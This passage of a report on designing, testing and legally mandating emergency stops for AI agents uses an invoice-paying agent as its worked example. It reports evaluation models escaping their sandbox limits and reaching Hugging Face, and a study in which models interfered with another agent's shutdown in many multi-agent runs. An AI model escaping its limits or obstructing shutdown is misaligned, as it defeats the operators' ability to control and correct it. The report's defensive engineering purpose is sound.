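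But OpenAI had limits, and they failed in July and again in September. Garman compares a model to water, which will find any crack in a foundation. If that is right, designers should expect some gaps in their limits, and how much a model does outside those limits will depend on how quickly it can be stopped. Better limits might have prevented the September escape, but once it had begun, only a working stop could shorten it.

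The choice is also less stark for a company that enforces its limits at a gateway, because it can then add most of an emergency stop with little extra work. But a company that starts with the emergency stop still has an agent that can make twelve payments a minute until somebody uses it.

### What it costs to build the controls in

Early controls cost something too, and most of the costs recur for as long as the agent runs.

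**Latency** is usually the smallest drawback, since a gate like Khan's adds only about a millisecond. But a one-hour hold that no supplier would notice would make an agent useless for booking the last seat on a flight. At OpenAI's scale, even a brief check became a burden, so Control Room relies on a cache.

Lost tasks matter more. In simulations, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed by up to seven percentage points. If the invoice agent's completion rate fell by that much, 28 of its 400 daily invoices would go back to the clerk. At ten minutes each, that is 4 hours and 40 minutes of work a day, more than half of one person's time. The real loss could be much smaller, since paying invoices is more uniform than the benchmark tasks, but a company should measure it before promising savings.

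The amount of work lost to false halts depends on how readily the monitor flags actions and whether the agent stops while people check an alert. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one invoice in 200, or two a day, and the agent stops for half an hour each time until someone clears the alert. The agent loses an hour of its eight-hour day, and about 50 invoices have to wait. Under OpenAI's rule for its most serious alerts, the activity continues while responders investigate, and they should pause it if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This avoids many false halts, but it would allow the invoice agent to make another 360 payments in that time, so stopping first is the better rule there. IT Brew raises the harder case of a shutdown that disrupts critical services built on the model.

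These three costs are the same per day whether the company installs the controls before launch or two years later. Waiting avoids them in the meantime but leaves the company unprotected. The comparison between early and late therefore depends mainly on engineering time, for which the published evidence is limited. Counts of lines of code per tool leave out the work of classifying effects, agreeing limits with the finance department and keeping a control service running at night.

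There is also a respectable argument for waiting, which is that many trial projects never lead to anything. Let B be the cost of building the controls in, R the cost of a planned retrofit, p the probability that the agent survives long enough to need them, and H the expected harm from running without them until then. Building in first is cheaper when

B < p × R + H

If building the controls in from the start takes ten working days, one trial in five survives and the trials can do no harm, building early saves time on average only if adding the controls later would take more than 50 days. Retrofitting could take five times as long, but nobody has shown that this is typical.

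In a trial with a live bank key, H is no longer close to zero. If all 396 payments in the earlier example were wrong, averaged 300 euros and could not be recovered, the loss would be 118,800 euros. The hourly limit would have kept it to 18,000 euros. Even a one-in-ten chance of such an episode makes the limit worth about 10,000 euros, which is probably more than it costs to write.

The company doesn't have to build everything at once. Some controls are easy to build at the start and hard to add later: an identity and a bank key that only this agent uses, a single path to the bank through a gateway that at first allows nearly everything, an idempotency key taken from the invoice number, and a register of every running job. OpenAI's long search for the last running models suggests how useful the register alone can be. Staging, elaborate policies and approval screens can wait until it's clear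 that the company will keep using the agent, as long as the gateway is there to attach them to. A trial agent that only drafts payments for the clerk to send doesn't need a bank key at all.

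## Hazard analysis, testing and restart

A company can build a gateway early and still find that its halt doesn't work. The operator may hesitate, the order may go to the wrong gateway, or the operator's key may have expired without anyone noticing. Engineers who design aircraft and chemical plants have methods for finding such faults before an accident, and most also suit agents.

### Analysing the stop order

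System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view of accidents as failures of control. An analyst takes four steps:

1. List the losses that the company wants to avoid, and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw who controls what, and what information each controller receives.
3. For each order that a controller can give, ask how it could be unsafe.
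4. Work out what could cause an unsafe order, or keep a safe one from taking effect.

For the invoice agent, the first step might give this list:

| Hazard | Loss it could lead to |
|---|---|
| The agent can start payments that the company doesn't owe | Money |
| The agent can send company data to outsiders | Confidential information |
| Nobody can send payments that are due | Suppliers stop delivering, or staff go without wages |
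| Nobody knows whether a payment went out | The company pays twice or not at all |

A halt removes the first two hazards but can create the last two, so the analyst has to examine the stop order as critically as any other.

In the second step, the analyst draws a chain from the clerk, who sees the invoices, to the operator, the gateway and the bank. Alerts, logs and the bank's records travel in the opposite direction. In the third step, the analyst considers four ways the stop order can be unsafe.

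| How the order can be unsafe | Example | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The clerk sees a forged account number but assumes that the operator already knows | Every clerk can block new payments without asking |
| Someone gives it when stopping does harm | A false alarm on payday stops a gateway that also sends wages | The order names one agent, and payroll has another way to pay |
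| It comes too late, too early or in the wrong sequence | The operator revokes the bank key before the company has collected four pending replies | The gateway refuses new payments first, and the operator revokes the key a minute later |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Someone lifts the halt while a false note about supplier 88 is still in memory, or it lasts a week because nobody knows who may lift it | A named person reviews the halt every day and lifts it only after fixed checks |

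The fourth step is to look for causes. People often fail to stop something even when they are able and required to. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation study in which pilots broke off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules required it every time. At OpenAI in June, the person on call advised against stopping the evaluation that later reached Hugging Face. A concrete trigger, such as "two payments to accounts that are not on the register", can help because the clerk then doesn't have to judge how serious the problem is.

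Automation is another remedy. Goryachev quotes a letter to Congress in which OpenAI describes "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as its end goal. Automatic stops reduce the risk of a missing order but increase the risk of a mistaken one, so a company that automates them has to examine the second row of the table more closely.

STPA gives no probabilities, and it covers only the paths the analysts have drawn. A diagram of OpenAI's sandboxes would probably have shown the package service as a harmless source of software. The analysis therefore has to be combined with tests designed to find paths nobody has drawn.

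### The harm a halt can do

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to Perez, Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. If the invoice agent had run only on Fable 5, the company using it would have needed another model or more than eight clerks to keep paying its suppliers on time.

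The government wanted to exclude some users, but everyone lost access because Anthropic had no narrower way to comply. The same can happen inside a company during an incident. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that organisations that can't tell how far an incident extends may resort to "excessive system-wide suspension". It proposes judging AI systems by how well people can observe them and contain a fault. A register of running jobs and a separate key for each agent help people do both.

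Small companies may suffer most when an upstream provider's AI model is halted. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says they are more likely to depend on a single frontier model. Gary Barlet of Illumio adds that a kill switch could cause disruption and economic harm if someone triggers it too readily or without clear standards.

Frequent false halts can also undermine the controls themselves. The security company Check Point warns in ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino* that users eventually work around controls that interrupt them too often. Check Point promotes steering agents back on course as an alternative to stopping them, but still recommends an immediate, automatic stop when an outsider has hijacked the agent.

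Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to settle two questions before an incident: what they can isolate without breaking production, and what doing nothing would cost. A company can turn the answers into a rule. Let p be the probability that an alarm is genuine, D the damage that a halt would prevent, and C the cost of a false halt. Halting is worthwhile when

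p × D > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + D)

Under the hourly limit on payments, a fault could cost the company up to 18,000 euros in the next hour. Suppose a false halt of the invoice agent alone costs 20 euros of a clerk's time. The operator should then halt it if the chance that the alarm is genuine is more than about 0.1%. If the only switch also stops wages on payday, at a cost of 10,000 euros, the threshold rises to 36%. A narrow stop is therefore safer because it does less harm and people can use it on weaker evidence.

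### Testing a stop that nobody uses

An unused stop mechanism can break unnoticed, for example when a network change cuts off the operator's console or the only person with a valid key leaves the company.

Suppose the stop path breaks unnoticed once every two years on average, a rate of λ = 0.5 per year. The probability that it is broken at time t after the last successful test is 1 − e^(−λt). If the company tests it at intervals of T years, the average probability over the whole interval is

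P = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

When λT is small, this is close to λT/2. With yearly tests, P = 1 − 0.393/0.5 ≈ 21%. A company that tests its stop once a year would therefore find it broken in about one emergency out of five.

| Time between tests | Chance that the stop is broken when needed |
|---|---|
| One year | 21% |
| Three months | 6% |
| One month | 2% |
| One week | 0.5% |
| One day | 0.07% |

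The formula rests on four assumptions:

- The stop path breaks at a constant rate, whatever its age.
- A test finds every fault, and staff repair it immediately.
- Testing doesn't break anything.
- The need to stop arises at a random moment that has nothing to do with the fault.

The second assumption is probably the least realistic. A refused payment shows that the gateway can refuse payments, but not that the operator's console can reach the gateway. Suppose one fault in ten is missed by the weekly test and found only by a thorough yearly one. The chance that the stop is broken then rises from 0.5% to about 2.9%. A good test therefore begins with a person giving the order and ends with a check of the bank's record. If a repair takes a day, the agent should stay halted for that day.

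The fourth assumption fails if the event that makes a stop necessary also disables the stop. In 2017, as Perez recounts, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the safety controllers, the computers that shut the plant down in an emergency. They found it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. An attacker who wants the invoice agent to keep paying would likewise try to disable the stop first. Frequent tests also help against this, but only if the attacker can't make a disabled stop pass them.

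A weekly test that blocks the invoice agent's payments for one minute delays about one invoice. Stopping an agent that controls machinery may be much more disruptive, so its designers might test parts of the stop path every week and the whole path during planned maintenance.

### Fault injection

In fault injection, testers break part of a system to see how the rest responds. They would normally do this on a copy of the invoice system connected to a simulated bank, which records every request but pays nobody.

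| Fault that the testers introduce | What should happen |
|---|---|
| They cut the link between the gateway and the control service | The gateway refuses payments once its lease runs out |
| They kill the gateway while four payments are in flight | No tool pays by another route, and the log lists four payments to check |
| The simulated bank makes a payment but withholds its reply | The company records "outcome unknown", and nothing repeats the payment |
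| They fill the log's disk and then order a stop | The stop takes effect anyway |
| They set the gateway's clock back by an hour | The lease lasts no longer than before |
| They replace the harness with one that ignores every stop message | The gateway refuses its payments |

The last test checks most directly that the halt doesn't depend on the model or the harness. It doesn't need a language model, because a short program that keeps requesting payments tests the halt more stringently than an agent that might stop on its own.

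Faults that depend on timing need many repetitions. If a stop fails in one case out of ten because two programs occasionally act in the wrong order, the chance that ten tests all pass is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

and it takes 44 tests to bring that chance down to 1%. One of the stop tests on Joshi's harness failed about this often. Testers can save time by giving the order at the worst moments, such as just after the gateway has approved a payment.

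### Stand-down drills

A stand-down drill tests people as well as software. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a drill in which an organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it can no longer access systems and is doing nothing. The article advises against giving agents any access until the organisation is sure they will obey. Checking that an agent has lost access is more useful than checking that it obeys, because an agent that obeys in a drill may not do so in an emergency.

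Homeland Security Newswire also insists on testing agents as a team, because tests of single agents would have missed what the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do together. An experiment reported in Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* supports this. Knecht, Schaller and colleagues tested 17 models, which interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of runs with several agents and in 8.4% of control runs. The settings were artificial, and interference works only if one agent has the means to restart or protect another, so a drill should check whether any agent does.

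For the invoice company, a realistic drill would have the agent working at full speed with four calls in flight. Its sub-agent would be e-mailing suppliers, and another payment would be due from the scheduler ten minutes later. The operator wouldn't know in advance when the fault would appear. The company passes if:

- the simulated bank receives no payment request that began more than ten seconds after the order;
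- the sub-agent has also lost its access, and no agent has restarted another;
- the scheduled payment stays in the queue;
- within a minute, each of the four calls has a recorded outcome or the mark "unknown";
- the payroll agent, which the order didn't name, keeps working;
- the same agent can't pay after it registers under a new identifier;
- a clerk who didn't build the system can give the order from the written instructions;
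- nothing resumes until an authorised person lifts the halt.

The company should also record how long the clerk and the operator took, even though this time isn't part of halt latency.

A copy of the system may differ from the real one. For example, an old bank key may remain only in the live configuration. The company therefore also needs a small live test. After ordering a stop, it can try to send one cent to its own account by every route it knows, including with the old key, and check that each attempt fails.

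A little evidence suggests that reminding people of an emergency stop makes them use it. After the fatal accident on the escalator near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign telling riders to press the emergency button. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, Perez reports, it stopped within about two minutes, compared with more than twenty the first time. This is only one case, and news of the death may have had more effect than the campaign.

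### A safety case for the halt

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Operators of hazardous plants have long had to produce similar documents. For the invoice agent, the claim could be that no payment begins under its bank key from ten seconds after a stop order until an authorised person restarts the agent. The argument for this claim has five steps, each of which can become invalid.

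| Step in the argument | Evidence | What voids it |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment goes through the gateway | Network tests find no other route, and the bank's records match the gateway's log | A programmer adds a tool, or the bank opens a new interface |
| The gateway refuses payments once someone has set the stop flag | Fault injection and checks of the gateway's code | A new version of the gateway |
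| Within ten seconds, the order arrives or the lease expires | Timings from the weekly tests, including some with the link cut | A move to another data centre, or an overdue test |
| The agent can't change the flag, the key or the clock | Attempts by testers to do so from the agent's position | New permissions, or a model that is better at hacking |
| No other program uses the key | The company's register of keys | Payroll borrows the key |

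The last column means that staff have to maintain the document. The company could have the gateway lower the agent's payment limit automatically when a test is overdue or someone installs new software, and restore it after a review.

Successful drills can't replace the other evidence. If a company passes 52 weekly drills in a row, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the stop fails in fewer than 5.6% of cases, because

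(1 − 0.056)⁵² ≈ 0.05

The company would need about 3,000 successful drills in a row to show by drills alone that the stop fails less than once in a thousand times. It has to get the rest of its confidence from checking the design.

Leveson has criticised safety cases because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. One remedy is to pay an outsider to look for flaws in each step of the argument. California may move towards independent checking. In September 2026, according to Financial Express, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms for frontier models and said that the mechanisms' effectiveness should be independently verified on an ongoing basis.

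### Official guidance on stopping and restarting

On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents. According to the National Law Review, the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, but can also be used by companies that deploy them.

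The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. They count an action as instructed if an attacker caused it through a prompt injection, so a forged invoice that steers the invoice agent causes an ordinary security incident. The distinction may help investigators, but an operator who has to decide within seconds usually can't tell which kind of incident it is, so the stop should work the same way for both.

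For shutdown, the agencies recommend that operators:

- build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent's activity quickly;
- automatically shut down the affected runs and pause similar agents;
- revoke the credentials that the agents have accessed;
- remove anything that could restart the activity, such as hidden code or communication channels.

The Vanguard USA also calls for shutdown policies that cover control failures and outages or tampering in the monitoring system, as well as agent misbehaviour. This applies the principle of failing closed to monitoring. The invoice company could follow it by halting payments when its monitor has sent nothing for a few minutes, though this would cause some false halts.

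The agencies also want operators to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), saved checkpoints, the agent's environment, its logs, and the actions that controls rejected. Rejected actions may show what the agent was trying to do before it succeeded. People should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them, presumably because a related model might share the same faults.

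A fast shutdown can destroy some of this evidence. Killing a sandbox erases whatever its programs held in memory, and the agencies also recommend infrastructure that operators discard after one use. The operator can stop the agent quickly and still preserve evidence by first cutting off the agent's keys and network access, then freezing and copying the sandbox, and deleting it last. The invoice company rents its model and can't preserve the weights, so it should at least record the exact model version and ask the provider to keep it available.

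Before a restart, the agencies advise operators to:

- rebuild from verified copies of the model, the harness and the tool settings;
- repair or report the weaknesses that the agent exploited;
- check that monitors, logs, network restrictions and the shutdown mechanism all work;
- check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it;
- record the decision to restart and the risk that remains.

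Senior leadership should be satisfied with that risk before anything resumes. For the invoice agent, the best test would be to replay the recorded tool calls against the gateway. If the company reran the model on the forged invoice, the model might behave differently by chance, so a clean run would prove little about the controls.

If an incident occurs during training and developers resume training on data from it, they may reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident or teach the model to hide that behaviour better. The agencies recommend designing recovery procedures that avoid both.

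On 1 May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, separate advice for companies that use agents but do not train them. According to *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026), the guidance concerns agents in critical infrastructure and defence, and recommends deploying them in stages, reassessing them as threats change and making people explicitly accountable. Its central instruction, as quoted by TinyFish, is to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency.

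This principle would support several choices that seem wasteful in daily use, such as the one-hour hold on payments. It also suggests introducing the invoice agent in stages. The agent could start by drafting payments, then pay ten suppliers, and get access to the rest only after the company has passed a drill at each stage.

### What the incident record shows

Perez's study of the AI Incident Database is the best available evidence on how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. It covers 1,213 incidents involving many kinds of AI, from chatbots to cars. In 972 of them (80%), the system was not stopped. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff built into the system. The rest came from companies, platforms, courts and government agencies.

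Financial Express goes too far in describing the 972 incidents as having "no usable stop". In 340 of them, someone could have stopped the system and didn't. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126.

For agentic systems the pattern was reversed, with technology missing in 30 cases and authority in only five. This gives limited support to the case for better software architecture, because only six of the 30 cases involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. Perez also labels the breakdown as exploratory because it was not among the hypotheses registered in advance. It shows that designers of self-driving cars and robots often lacked a way to detect the danger and stop in time, but it provides little evidence about agents that pay invoices.

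Two language models, Claude and Codex, coded the incidents independently. In about 80% of cases they agreed on what had stopped the system, and in about 60% they agreed on whether a stop was feasible. Some agreement is due to chance, especially when most cases fall into one category. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. The models can also make the same mistake. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and changed the coding of five.

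The split between missing authority and missing technology is less certain still, since Perez has no measure of agreement for it. It also depends on a coding rule that counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. The database collects reported harms, so a stop that prevented all harm would rarely appear in it. The 80% figure is therefore little evidence of how often stops work in general.

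### Legal duties to provide a stop

Seven of the forty instruments that Perez surveyed have binding stop requirements: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU act, one of the Korean acts and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. The requirements in the other four apply to a service or to permission to use it. The California act, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

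Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in a stop button, which no public authority may press itself. The provider must also describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use. The company that uses the system assigns the overseers, and under Article 26(5) it must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

The article sets no time limit for the halt and doesn't require the stop to work without the model's cooperation. A provider could comply with the wording by adding a button that only sends the model a message. However, a recital, which is an explanatory passage with no binding force of its own, calls for built-in constraints that the system can't override, and this gives a court grounds to expect more. An agent that only pays supplier invoices is probably not a high-risk system under the Act, so the article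 wouldn't require the invoice company to build a stop.

The United States has no federal law of this kind. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on 23 July, would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents, including a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from such a model, and that defying an emergency shutdown order could cost up to $20 million a day.

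The bill went to a House subcommittee, and in September The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) described it as stalled. NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'* reports that a rival Senate proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, would also require shutdown mechanisms but leave companies in control of them. According to ITPro, on 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to pass that proposal quickly, and eight days later a House member introduced a bill of the same name. None of these bills had become law by early October.

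Even if Congress passed the House bill, the invoice company would have no new duty, because it doesn't develop frontier models. But an order under the law could, without warning, take away the model its agent runs on. The harness, the bank key and any queued payments would remain, so the company would need its own halt to bring them to a safe state.
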